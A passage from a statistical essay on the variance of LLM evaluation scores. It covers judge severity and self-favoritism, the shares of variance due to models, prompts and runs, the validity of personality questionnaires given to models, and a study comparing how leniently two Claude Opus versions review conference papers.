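Rᵥₚᵣ is how far this reply differs from the average reply in its cell. Jⱼ is the judge's overall severity, which raises or lowers every score the judge gives. (RJ)ᵥₚᵣⱼ is the judge's disagreement with other judges over this particular reply, and (VJ)ᵥⱼ is any special treatment of one version. (PJ)ₚⱼ is the same for a wording. E now stands only for rating noise, the difference between one rating and the average this judge would give the same reply. (The equation leaves out the three-way interaction of version, wording and judge to keep it short.)

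If the same judges rate both versions, severity cancels. A strict judge that takes a point off every reply lowers A's average from 3.5 to 2.5 and C's from 4.5 to 3.5, and the gap is still 1.0. The wording-by-judge effect cancels too. But if the judge also gives C an extra half point because C writes the way it does, the gap becomes 1.5. With N replies per version, nⱼ judges and nₖ ratings of each reply by each judge, the judges add this much to the error variance of the gap:

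2 × [σ²(vj)/nⱼ + σ²(rj)/(N nⱼ) + σ²(e)/(N nⱼ nₖ)]

More replies shrink every term except the first. If σ²(vj) is 0.1, the standard error cannot fall below 0.45 with one judge or 0.20 with five.

A judge's severity does not cancel out if different judges score the two versions, which can happen when a tester compares new scores with old ones from an earlier judge. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 did, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than its predecessor. All five pairs of older and newer judges differed by more than chance, though the smallest shift was 19 points. Checking each judge's correlation with human scores would not have revealed its severity, because all 12 correlations were between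 .47 and .56 even though the strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart.

The remedy is to keep the old version's replies and have the new judge rate them again. Going back to the old judge may be impossible, as Sunkavalli found when the provider cut off access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study. Scoring the same 20 essays with both judges would usually have detected four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays.

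### Rating a stored reply again

The run variance of 0.5 in the warmth example has two sources. The version writes a different reply each time, and the judge may give the same reply a 6 on one occasion and a 7 on another. To separate them, the tester saves each reply and sends it to the same judge again. Because the text hasn't changed, any variance among the repeat ratings of a reply is rating noise. If that variance is 0.2, the remaining 0.3 comes from differences between the replies.

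Rating a second reply usually reduces error more than rating the same reply twice. With eight ratings per version, rating eight replies once gives an error variance of 0.5/8 = 0.063 for each version's average, while rating four replies twice gives 0.3/4 + 0.2/8 = 0.100. Repeat ratings are mainly useful in a pilot, or when producing a reply takes far more resources than rating it, as with a long simulated conversation.

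The 0.3 is not purely a property of the replies, however. A judge that marks down exclamation marks will do so every time it sees the same reply, so repeating the rating cannot expose the habit. That requires a second judge. Sunkavalli had each judge score every essay three times, which separates all of these effects:

| Source | Share of variance in a single score | Standard deviation in points |
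|---|---|---|
| Essay | 56.7% | 117 |
| Judge severity | 16.7% | 64 |
| Judge-by-essay | 14.3% | 59 |
| Repeat rating | 7.8% | 43 |

The essay topic and its interaction with the judge account for the rest. Averaging three ratings from one judge reduces the rating noise from 43 points to 25 but doesn't change the judge's severity or its bias for or against particular essays. Much of the noise came from running the judges at a temperature of 0.7. Lowering the temperature to zero removed between 38% and 100% of the noise, depending on the judge, but hardly changed average severity, so a judge that gives nearly the same rating every time can still disagree with every other judge.

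*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) reports even more disagreement between models that scored the same texts. Averaged over the qualities scored, differences between the texts accounted for only 34.4% of the variance, and systematic differences between models accounted for 33.4%. The remaining 32.2% combines disagreement over particular texts with rating noise, because the statistical model has no separate term for repeat ratings.

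Judges can agree on the average score and still disagree about which texts are better. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compared two trained human raters with seven language models on 120 essays by 30 learners of Chinese. The models varied less in severity than the humans but disagreed more about how the students ranked. With two raters and two task types of two tasks each, the generalizability coefficient was 0.81 for humans and 0.71 for models. On one task type, adding a second model to a panel of one human and one model lowered the coefficient, because the models then had two-thirds of the weight.

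Sunkavalli found the opposite for severity. On English essays, the spread between language models was 8 to 15 times the spread estimated from two trained raters. The models in Song and colleagues' study had seen sample essays for different score levels, which may have aligned their severity. Both studies also had only two human raters, too few for a good estimate of the human spread. For comparing versions, the disagreement over order is more worrying, since a judge's severity would cancel out if it scored both versions.

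The dependability of automated scores can also vary with the text being scored. Gui (2026), in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, treated 24 configurations of an essay-scoring program as the facet. The dependability index fell from 0.88 for essays with the most predictable vocabulary to 0.84 for those with the least predictable. A new model version with a more varied style might therefore get slightly less dependable scores than the old one.

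### The judge's share in a safety benchmark

Messing measured judge effects on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, the non-profit that paid Messing's salary for the work. GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1 each answered 36 prompts. Messing dropped three refusals, which left 141 prompt-reply pairs. Three judges classified every pair as safe or unsafe. The full design used five wordings of the judges' instructions and eight repeat ratings.

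| Source | Share of the variance of the mean score |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Item, within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item-by-judge | 16.7% |
| Wording-by-judge | 12.4% |
| Wording | under 0.5% |

The three terms that involve the judge add up to 73%, and their total ranged from 68% to 83% when Messing left out one judge at a time.

These shares apply to the variance of the mean over all the items and are very different for a single rating. Messing's formula for the variance of the mean divides the item-by-judge variance by both the number of items and the number of judges, but divides the judge variance only by the number of judges. Without the division by 141 items, the item-by-judge component is about 54 times as large as the judge component. The judges therefore disagreed mostly about particular replies, especially the 6% of borderline cases. Averaging over many items largely removes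 such disagreements, but not a judge's general tendency to call replies unsafe.

The figure for wording measures the effect of rewording the judges' instructions. The replies were already stored, so it does not measure how the tested models would have answered a reworded question. Rewording mattered more for the judges than the main effect suggests, because some judges were affected more than others.

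This is good evidence against relying on one judge to measure the level of a safety score. Messing projects that using three judges with three wordings, once each, would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one judge and one wording, at nine times the cost. The full design would cost 120 times as much and cut it by only another 5%.

The study is much less informative about comparisons between the four models. The judge and wording-by-judge terms, together 56% of the variance, would cancel if the same judges used the same instructions for two models. The interaction between judge and tested model would remain, and Messing acknowledges that the analysis omits it. If one judge were lenient toward Grok, that leniency would mostly be counted in the item-by-judge term, which the formula divides by 141 as if disagreements between judges were independent from one reply to the next. But the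 same leniency would apply to all of Grok's replies, so adding more replies would not reduce it.

### Judges that favor particular models

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models rate one another's replies and their own. One of their tests, MindEval, simulates ten-turn mental-health conversations and scores the model from 1 to 5 for qualities such as empathy and safety. The five judges gave these average scores to two of the models:

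| Judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.86 | 4.04 | −0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.67 | 4.51 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.05 | 3.76 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.72 | 3.95 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.84 | 3.39 | 1.45 |

The gap in the last column still ranges from slightly negative to almost a point and a half, even though severity cancels out there. When all 25 averages are split the same way as the warmth grid, severity common to all tested models accounts for about 55% of the judge variance on MindEval and 61% on MT-Bench. The rest is judge-by-model variation, which remains in a comparison no matter how many conversations the judges read.

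Some of this looks like favoritism. Claude scored itself 0.41 points above the average it received from the five judges, and scored each of the other four models below their averages. The evidence that Qwen favors itself is weaker. Qwen tied itself for first place on MT-Bench, where the panel ranked it last, but it gave all five models between 7.87 and 8.02 out of 10, and a judge that barely distinguishes between models will seem to favor any weak one. Llama rated Qwen's replies even higher than Qwen did.

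A judge may favor two releases from its own model family about equally, in which case the favoritism cancels out when they are compared. The favoritism probably won't cancel if the judge is one of the two versions.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute propose estimating these effects in the same analysis that compares the tested models. The model in Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, is an ordinal logistic one with Bayesian estimation. Its hidden score is

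φ = β₀ + β₁(judge) + β₂(tested model) + β₃(judge, tested model)

where β₁ is severity, β₂ the difference between the tested models and β₃ a separate adjustment for each pairing of judge and model. In their example, a human and two language-model judges score replies from two models, each from the same family as one of the judges. The estimates pointed to favoritism, but the intervals overlapped and a firm conclusion would have needed more data. All their data are simulated, so the example shows how the method works and not how large the effect is in practice.

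The pairing adjustments are not constrained to sum to zero, so the data alone cannot determine whether a model's high scores belong in β₂ or β₃. A difference of differences avoids this problem. On MindEval, Claude as judge scored itself 1.45 points above GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 as judge scored Claude 0.29 points above itself, so the two judges differ by 1.16 points. This doesn't show which judge is biased, so it helps to include human ratings.

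Dubois and colleagues can also add terms for items and for judge-by-item disagreement. In another simulation, Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic, was below zero, which normally suggests that the judges are useless. Agreement rose substantially after the researchers removed each judge's average severity. Such a panel could be adequate for comparing two versions.

Judges may also favor longer replies, a bias that the AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* mentions alongside favoritism toward models from the judge's own family. If a new version writes more, it may score higher for warmth without being warmer. The tester can add reply length as a predictor, but if the version expresses warmth by writing more about the user's problem, this adjustment removes part of the real change. It is best to report the gap between versions with and without the adjustment.

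### Averaging over judges

Averaging over several judges reduces the error from severity, disagreement over replies and favoritism, as long as the judges err in different directions. Not every judge has to rate every reply. Zhu and colleagues rotate the judges, assigning one to each reply, so that each judge's average offset cancels and the budget covers more replies. The same judge should rate both versions' replies to a given question.

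A test on MT-Bench used five ratings per question for each model. When a single judge gave all the ratings, the top model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of resamples. Having all five judges rate one reply reduced this to 27%, and rotating the judges reduced it to 20%. Each method was compared with the panel's own average, so the test measures how well the method recovers the panel's opinion, not whether that opinion is right.

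A bias that the judges share is part of that average. If each judge's bias toward version C has variance σ², and the biases of any two judges have correlation ρ, the variance of the average bias over n judges is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If judges' errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.5 between judges, averaging five judges reduces the standard deviation only to 0.39, and no number of judges can bring it below 0.35. If every judge adds exactly half a point for version C's longer replies, the estimated judge-by-version variance is zero, and the confidence interval narrows around a gap that is half a point too favorable to C.

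Models trained in similar ways are likely to share biases. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) examined 174 reward models, which are trained to score replies. Each additional model helped only a little, which the paper attributes to the models coming from a few closely related training recipes. Five judges from different companies are therefore probably more useful than five from one company, although different companies may also train on similar data.

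To detect a bias that all the judges share, the tester needs ratings from outside the panel. Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human scores to correct each judge's severity, which reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160. Applying the same correction to both versions would cancel out when the tester compares them. People therefore have to rate replies from both versions, so that the tester can check whether the gap between versions in the human ratings matches the gap in the judges' ratings of the same replies.

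## How much variance lies between models, wordings and runs

The shares in the warmth example were invented. Estimates from published studies of real models vary widely, and the model's share alone ranges from about 3% to 51%. Almost all of these studies compare models from different companies or of different sizes. Successive releases of one product will usually be more alike, so the published shares probably overstate how much of the variance a change of version would explain.

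Haase and Gonnermann-Müller used the design closest to the warmth grid. In December 2025 they gave ten prompts to 12 models and collected 100 replies for each combination, with no system message and with each provider's default settings. Every prompt asked for uses for a plastic bottle, a standard test of creativity. A scoring program rated the originality of each idea from 1 to 5, and a reply's originality was the average over its ideas. Its fluency was the number of ideas. The shares are fractions of the total variance in single replies:

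| Source | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Model-by-prompt | 12.07% | 10.83% |
| Run | 10.56% | 33.70% |

(The 10.83% is what the other three fluency shares leave over.)

### Strategies and wordings

The 36% for originality includes the effect of added strategies as well as rewording, so it does not mean that rewording a request matters almost as much as changing the model. All ten prompts set the same task. One is a plain baseline, and five add a strategy, such as an example to follow, a warning against generic ideas or the sentence "You are the most creative person on the planet." The other four make minor changes, by paraphrasing the request, reordering it, adding a formatting rule or filling it with typing errors.

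Three of the strategies raised average originality from about 3.5 to between 3.8 and 3.9, while the minor changes left it between 3.48 and 3.63. A model that gives more unusual ideas after a warning against generic ones is following an instruction, which is different from being sensitive to wording.

The paper lists the average and standard deviation for every combination of model and prompt, so the mean-square method from the warmth example also works on part of the data. For all ten prompts, it gives shares within about one percentage point of the published ones. For the baseline and the four minor changes alone, it attributes 66% of the variance to the model, 10% to the prompt, 6% to their interaction and 18% to runs. The 10% is the relevant figure for the effect of ordinary rewording. It may be slightly high, because the paraphrase also includes a request for ideas "that go beyond typical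 uses", and it raised every model's average.

When comparing models, the interaction between model and prompt matters more than the prompt's main effect. Gemini 3 Pro came first or second on every prompt, while Grok 4.1 came first with the most-creative-person prompt and 11th with the prompt that asks for step-by-step thinking. The order of closely related models can also change. GPT-5.1 led GPT-5.2 by 0.47 points on the most-creative-person prompt but trailed it by 0.08 under the formatting rule.

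The published confidence intervals understate the uncertainty in the shares. The interval for the prompt's share of the variance in originality runs from 35.82% to 37.14%. Haase and Gonnermann-Müller calculated it by resampling the 100 replies within each combination of model and prompt, so it reflects how much the share would change with another 100 replies to the same prompts from the same models, but not with different prompts. If prompt effects follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the prompt variance from ten prompts runs from about half the estimate to more than three times the estimate, even if every average is exact.

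### One prompt and many questions

Some designs keep the wording constant and vary the question. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models rate more than 100,000 English words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant, concrete or moral each word is. Each model rated each word five times at a temperature of 1, for a total of 74.9 million ratings. Kriegmair and Wulff fitted a separate mixed-effects model to each scale, with random effects for the word, the model and the combination of the two.

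Averaged over the scales, differences between words that all the models agreed on accounted for 32.1% of the variance, and the model-by-word interaction accounted for 16.9%. The remaining half came from the models' main effects and the noise between repeated ratings. To check the interaction, Kriegmair and Wulff simulated data without one and refitted the mixed-effects model 100 times. The estimated interaction never exceeded 0.033% of the variance. They also found that a model's peculiar reactions to words on one scale were easier to predict from its own reactions on the other 13 scales than from other models' reactions. Neither random noise nor an oddity in the prompt for a single scale would produce that pattern.

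They call the interaction "idiosyncrasy" and the model's main effect "bias", which is the reverse of what most version comparisons need. If a new version rated every word one point more pleasant than the old one, the whole change would count as bias. Their reason for the label is sound, though. A model that rates everything as more moral than other models do may be more lenient or may just tend to give high numbers, and a test with one scale and one prompt cannot distinguish the two.

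The lowest published share of variance between models is about 3% of the total, for scores on a personality questionnaire. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) first checked whether the items in five questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) make sense for a language model, and found that only adapted items did. They then gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families.

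Whether the scores are reliable despite that figure depends on what makes up the other 97%. Some of it could be differences between items, since almost any assistant will agree that it "is a reliable worker" and deny that it "starts quarrels with others". Those differences cancel when models are compared on the same items. Some could be chance. If all 97% were independent noise, an average of 100 answers would still have a generalizability coefficient of 0.03/(0.03 + 0.97/100), or 0.76. But if much of it came from models reacting differently to one set of instructions, more answers under those instructions would not help.

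A small share can therefore coexist with stable differences between models. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave models repeated questionnaires in several languages. Scores varied less within a model than between models, and the researchers could identify a model from its pattern of answers, including the questions for which it gave no usable score. Identification worked less well across languages. These results come from comparing repeated profiles of the same model with profiles of other models, whereas the 3% is a share of all the variance in the scores.

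### Reliable scores that measure something else

Zierahn and colleagues report a more serious problem with personality scores than the 3%. Four of the five traits correlated with one another at .92 or higher. Two scores with a correlation of .92 share 85% of their variance, so a model's agreeableness score would add little information to its conscientiousness score, although the two traits are separate in people. Zierahn and colleagues also found that instruction-trained models scored higher on socially desirable traits than their base versions. A new version that scores higher on agreeableness may therefore have a stronger tendency to describe itself favorably in every respect.

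This is a problem of validity, which is whether a score measures the trait it is named after. Variance components can establish only reliability, which is whether the score would come out the same in another test of the same kind. A questionnaire can be very reliable and still measure the wrong thing, just as a bathroom scale can consistently read three kilos too high.

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer and Garcia (2026) gave 56 models a set of personality and risk tests and compared the results with those of large human samples. Between 81% and 90% of the variation between models came from response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale or one labeled option whatever the item says. In humans, response bias accounted for 9% to 16%. A model with this bias might agree both that it "is talkative" and that it "tends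 to be quiet". If the questionnaire had only items of the first kind, the model would look extraverted.

More capable models showed less of this bias toward agreeing with any statement. That complicates comparisons over time, because a stronger new version could get different trait scores only because its answers depend more on what the items say. Meyer and Garcia conclude that the profiles are artifacts of the test rather than properties of the models. The evidence supports this conclusion for the named traits. But the bias itself may be a property of the model, since it could also affect how a model responds to a user's false claim.

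A questionnaire written for language models does not necessarily avoid the problem. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) started with 240 items and kept 100, in five groups with names such as responsiveness, guardedness and verbosity. It reports excellent reliability, with correlations of at least .965 between runs. But when the researchers measured the same qualities with direct statements and with described scenarios, the models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −.067. A tester who used only one format would not have seen this disagreement.

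Models' answers about themselves also poorly predict their behavior. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), 11 models with assigned personas answered Big Five items about as consistently as people do, with average Cronbach's alphas between 0.79 and 0.86, but their scores correlated with their behavior at only about .06 to .07. Measurement noise in the questionnaire can't explain so weak a correlation, because correcting for it at a reliability of 0.8 would raise .07 only to about .08. Jung (2026), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, found similar failures with tests of sexism, racism and morality, and some scores even correlated negatively with the models' behavior in realistic tasks.

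A precisely measured gap between two versions' scores on a questionnaire is good evidence that they answer it differently. To claim that the new version is warmer, the tester also needs to score its replies to people who want comfort.

### The spread of one item and the spread of a trait

Some researchers report the spread of answers without dividing it into components. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model's answers change when the questions are reordered. Its framework, PERSIST, uses 44 Big Five items and 27 items on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy, each rated from 1 to 5. The models answered the items one at a time in 250 random orders, with earlier items and answers left in the conversation. The temperature was zero, so most of the spread should come from those earlier items and answers.

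The number of models differs between parts of the paper. The abstract gives 25 open models, while the methods section lists 29 models, two of which are Anthropic's closed Claude models. Six of the 29 were used only in the reasoning tests, which leaves 23 for everything else. The comparisons by size also use 23 (19 small models and 4 with at least 50 billion parameters).

Larger models gave steadier answers, but Tosato and colleagues emphasize that even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3. Only one model in the size comparison, Llama 3.1 405B, is that large. The researchers also warn that answers two or three standard deviations from the average could appear as sudden shifts in behavior. On this scale, such an answer can be only one point from the usual one. If a model answers 4 ("agree") nine times out of ten and 5 ("strongly agree") the rest of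 the time, its standard deviation is 0.3, and each 5 is three standard deviations above its average.

The figure is also an average over single items, and a trait score combines several. If n items each have a standard deviation of s across runs, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of their average is

s × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n]

The Big Five questionnaire has about nine items per trait. If each item has a standard deviation of s = 0.3, the trait score has a standard deviation of 0.10 when the items vary independently, 0.18 when their correlation is 0.3, and the full 0.3 only when they all rise and fall together. Some correlation is likely, because a model that calls itself reserved at the start of the conversation may give consistent answers later. A drift toward agreeing with everything would partly cancel out, since some items are scored in the opposite direction.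 The item figure is therefore an upper limit on the spread of a trait score whose items all vary by about that much, and it is an even poorer guide to the uncertainty of an average over 250 runs.

The other PERSIST tests show that the spread depends on the test conditions:

| Condition | Effect on the spread of answers to an item |
|---|---|
| 100 paraphrases of each item, compared with reordering | Larger in the 4 big models, no clear difference in the 19 small ones |
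| Keeping the earlier conversation | Smaller in the big models, much larger in the small ones |
| Reasoning before answering | Larger |
| Persona of a Buddhist monk or a teacher | Smaller |
| Persona with schizophrenia | Larger |
| Antisocial persona | No clear difference |

The abstract attributes higher variability to misaligned personas in general, although only one of the two clinical personas showed it. For the finding about conversations, Tosato and colleagues reported a p-value below 0.001 from a signed-rank test. With four models, that test cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.125, so they must have counted individual questions as separate observations. The result therefore describes those four models rather than large models in general. It is still a reason for testers to start a new conversation for each item. Otherwise, a difference in spread between two versions may come partly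 from how each is affected by its own earlier answers.

### Rewording compared with rerunning

A tester choosing between more wordings and more runs needs to measure the variance from both in the same test. In the originality data with only the baseline and the minor changes, the prompt and its interaction with the model together accounted for 16% of the variance, and runs accounted for 18%. Rewording the prompt changed a reply's score about as much as rerunning it. When two models are compared, the prompt's main effect cancels, which leaves 6% from wording, through its interaction with the model, and 18% from runs.

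Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, compared the same two sources of variance for cultural values. They asked 12 models ten questions from an international survey, on subjects such as national pride, trust in other people and whether abortion is justifiable. In one stage, they repeated each question ten times with different seeds. In another, they asked it once under each of 30 system messages, which combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten ways of telling the model to answer as an ordinary human being. The survey questions stayed the same, so the 30 "rewordings" measure sensitivity to the system message.

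Their measure of noise is a ratio of standard deviations:

noise-to-signal ratio = (SD across seeds + SD across prompts) / SD between models

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 usable pairs of model and question (42%), and the highest was 5.56. Nguyen and Ahmad treat a ratio above 1 as a failure of validity, which is strict for two reasons. First, adding standard deviations exaggerates the combined noise, as they acknowledge. If the standard deviation is 0.6 across seeds, 0.6 across prompts and 1.0 between models, the ratio is 1.2 and the pair fails, although the combined noise variance is only 0.72, compared with 1 between models. Second, the rule is based on the noise in a single answer, so averaging over many seeds and prompts could still give a precise estimate for a pair that fails.

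The ratio is probably too high for some commercial models. The open models answered the 30 prompts at a temperature of zero, but Nguyen and Ahmad list the providers' default temperatures for the commercial models at every stage. Each prompt got only one answer, so GPT-4o's spread across prompts also includes random variation, and the formula then adds the spread across seeds. This double counting may partly explain why GPT-4o failed on six of the ten questions. The ratio is biased downward for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic offers no seed setting and the model's measured spread across seeds was zero on every question, so Nguyen and Ahmad call its ratios lower bounds.

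The effect of tone varied between models. On a two-dimensional map of cultural values, changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11. On average, the friendly and combative tones both pushed the models in the same direction, so part of the shift would cancel when comparing models, but the difference between Mistral's and Qwen's shifts would remain.

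On the right-or-wrong tests in *Brittlebench*, rewording accounts for up to half of the variance in a single model's results, though that figure includes any chance variation between runs. The effect depends heavily on the kind of rewording. Averaged over six multiple-choice tests, typing errors and spacing changes lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by up to 6.5 points, and paraphrases lowered it by up to 0.4. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the drops were up to 9.3 and 5.7 points. These figures are for the most harmful change of each kind, so chance inflates them somewhat. A tester who used only typing errors would still conclude that both models are fragile, while one who used only paraphrases would see a problem mainly in GPT-5. *Brittlebench* also reports that a single change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases, though even a swap between two nearly tied models counts.

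*The Dice Roll Method* can't add to this comparison, because it doesn't estimate prompt and model differences separately.

### Why the shares disagree

| Study | Models | What varied | Main figures | Measured against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haase and Gonnermann-Müller, originality | 12 | Ten prompts, five of them strategies | Model 41%, prompt 36%, run 11% | All variance of single replies |
| The same, minor changes only | 12 | Baseline and four minor changes | Model 66%, prompt 10%, run 18% | All variance of single replies |
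| Haase and Gonnermann-Müller, fluency | 12 | Ten prompts, five of them strategies | Model 51%, prompt 4%, run 34% | All variance of single replies |
| Kriegmair and Wulff | 10 | Words, with one prompt per scale | Word 32%, model-by-word 17% | All variance of single ratings |
| Zierahn and colleagues | 244 | Big Five items | Model 3% | Total variance of scores |
| Meyer and Garcia | 56 | Personality and risk tests | Response bias 81–90% | Variance between models only |
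| Nguyen and Ahmad | 12 | 30 system messages, ten seeds | Noise above signal in 42% of pairs | Standard deviation between models |
| Tosato and colleagues | 23 | 250 question orders | Above 0.3 points in the largest model | Points on the answer scale |
| *Brittlebench* | 8 | Typing errors, padding, added text, paraphrases | Rewording up to 50% | Variance within one model |

Variance shares depend heavily on the trait being measured, even when the models and method stay the same. When ten models rated words in Kriegmair and Wulff's data, the model-by-word share ran from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for how strongly it suggests a man or a woman. The models may have learned much the same associations for pleasantness but quite different ones for gender. Because shares vary this much between traits, one estimated for refusals is a poor guide to the share for warmth.

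A single unusual model can also greatly increase the share of variance due to the model. Gemini 3 Pro scored far above the others for originality. On the five prompts that comprise the baseline and the minor changes, leaving it out lowers the model's share from 66% to 39% and raises the share for runs from 18% to 33%. On the same prompts, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 differ by only 0.07 points, while the estimated variance between all 12 models implies a typical gap of about 0.24 between two of them. A study of only one company's releases could have found a far smaller share for the model, even with equally good data.

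The shares depend as much on what a study counts as a prompt as on which models it includes. The prompt's share for originality fell from 36% to 10% when the strategies were removed, and Messing's deliberately similar prompts for multiple-choice questions accounted for only 2.7% of the variance. Some studies also leave part of the variance out of the denominator. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026), which tested personality questionnaires on 13 open models, concludes that features of the prompt often make up a substantial part of the *explained* variance. If explained variance excludes random variation between runs, the other shares look larger. For example, leaving that variation out of the fluency results would raise the model's share from 51% to 77%.

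The fluency results also depend on using the raw number of ideas. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 averaged more than 150 ideas per reply, while the other ten models each averaged fewer than 50. The most-creative-person prompt reduced the number of ideas in all 12 models and cut the overall average from 58 to 20, yet prompts took only 4% of the variance because the differences between models were much larger. Runs took 34%, but GPT-5.1 alone contributed about 61% of that run variance, and GPT-5.1 and two versions of Qwen 3 together contributed 93%. For the baseline prompt, the standard deviation between runs was 132 ideas for GPT-5.1 and 1.5 for Mistral Nemo. Analyzing the logarithm of the count, so that differences are measured as percentages, would probably give the prompt a larger share and would depend less on the models that write the longest lists.

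## Comparisons of successive versions of the same model

Few studies compare successive versions of the same model. In the best known, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks. Most published variance shares, including the 3% for personality scores, come from other kinds of comparison.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that some of these results reflected changes of habit, not losses of ability. The June version of GPT-4 wrapped its code in formatting marks, and the test counted the code as broken because it no longer ran. Another test, of whether the model could identify primes, used only prime numbers, so a switch from usually guessing "prime" to usually guessing "not prime" would look like a loss of mathematical ability. The objection matters less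 in tests of character, where testers are looking for changes of habit.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou also asked the same version the same questions again. According to Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, its answers differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in the other. Such rates are a baseline for any count of changed answers. If two versions differ on 10% of questions and each differs from itself on 7%, most of the 10% would probably have appeared without an update.

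### Two versions of Claude Opus as reviewers

A far larger change appears when language models review research papers. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026), 20 models reviewed submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, before the conference made its decisions. Each model read a paper's main text, filled in the conference's review form and gave a rating from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). The accept share, the fraction of papers a model rates 3 or 4, measures leniency, which is at least close to a character trait.

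In the main sample, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, accepted 82% of the papers, and Opus 5.5, released in September, accepted 12%. Human reviewers gave a 3 or 4 in 31% of their reviews of these papers. On the 22 papers that both versions reviewed, the gap was 68 percentage points. Opus 5.5 rejected 15 papers that Opus 4.6 had accepted and accepted none that Opus 4.6 had rejected. When Guo repeated the reviews, each version changed its decision on only one paper.

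Guo then preregistered a test on randomly drawn submissions. Among the 183 with valid reviews from both versions, the accept share fell from 62% to 10%, a paired difference of 52 percentage points (95% interval 45 to 58). Again, no paper moved up. Random variation in the replies cannot explain this result.

To see whether the instructions explained it, Guo changed them in three ways. The original prompt had a calibration sentence telling the model that most submissions are not accepted and that it should neither inflate nor deflate its scores. One change removed this sentence, and another replaced it with a statement that about 30% of papers are accepted. Guo had run both versions through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which supplies its own system message. The third change replaced that message with "You are a helpful assistant."

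| Condition | Opus 4.6 | Opus 5.5 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main prompt | 82% | 12% | 68 |
| No calibration sentence | 95% | 21% | 74 |
| Stated acceptance rate of 30% | 92% | 12% | 79 |
| One-line system message | 57% | 12% | 43 |

(Where the gap differs from one version's figure minus the other's, it covers only the papers that both versions reviewed.) No change moved either version by more than 25 points, and the gap between them was always at least 43 points. Stating the acceptance rate did not bring the versions closer together; Opus 4.6 moved further from 30% and Opus 5.5 did not move.

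The last row shows an interaction between model version and system message. The shorter message lowered Opus 4.6's score by 25 points and changed none of Opus 5.5's 24 ratings. A tester who used only the Claude Code message would have overstated the gap between versions for users of the plain message by more than half.

Opus 5.5's acceptance rate had little room to fall, however. The shorter message lowered Opus 4.6's log-odds of accepting a paper by about 1.2, and the same shift would have taken Opus 5.5 from three accepted papers out of 24 to about one. On the log-odds scale, the evidence for an interaction therefore consists of two papers that Opus 5.5 might have rejected but didn't.

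Each of Guo's three changes altered what the instructions asked for as well as their wording. The study therefore shows that the gap persists under some substantial changes of instruction, but it does not estimate the version-by-wording component illustrated by the warmth example.

### Exchanging the critiques

The model first writes down the paper's strengths and weaknesses, and then gives a rating based on them. Opus 5.5 could be more severe because it finds more faults or because it judges the same faults more harshly.

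Guo separated the two by exchanging critiques between the versions. After removing every score and every sentence about acceptance or rejection, Guo gave each critique to both versions in a new session, without the paper, and asked what rating it supported. On a second batch of 57 papers, the accept shares were:

| | Rated by Opus 4.6 | Rated by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques by Opus 4.6 | 25% | 44% |
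| Critiques by Opus 5.5 | 0% | 7% |

The share is 31 points lower on average for the later version's critiques than for the earlier version's. The difference is 25 points when Opus 4.6 rates the critiques and 37 when Opus 5.5 does. Opus 5.5 rates the same text more leniently than Opus 4.6, which raises the share by 13 points on average.

This leaves part of the gap unexplained. In their full reviews, Opus 4.6 accepted 58% of these papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 14%, a gap of 44 points. When Opus 4.6 saw only its own critiques, it accepted 25%, 33 points lower than in its full reviews. For Opus 5.5 the difference was 7 points. Guo calls the 26-point change between these two differences the verdict term. The three terms add up to the whole gap (−31 + 13 − 26 = −44).

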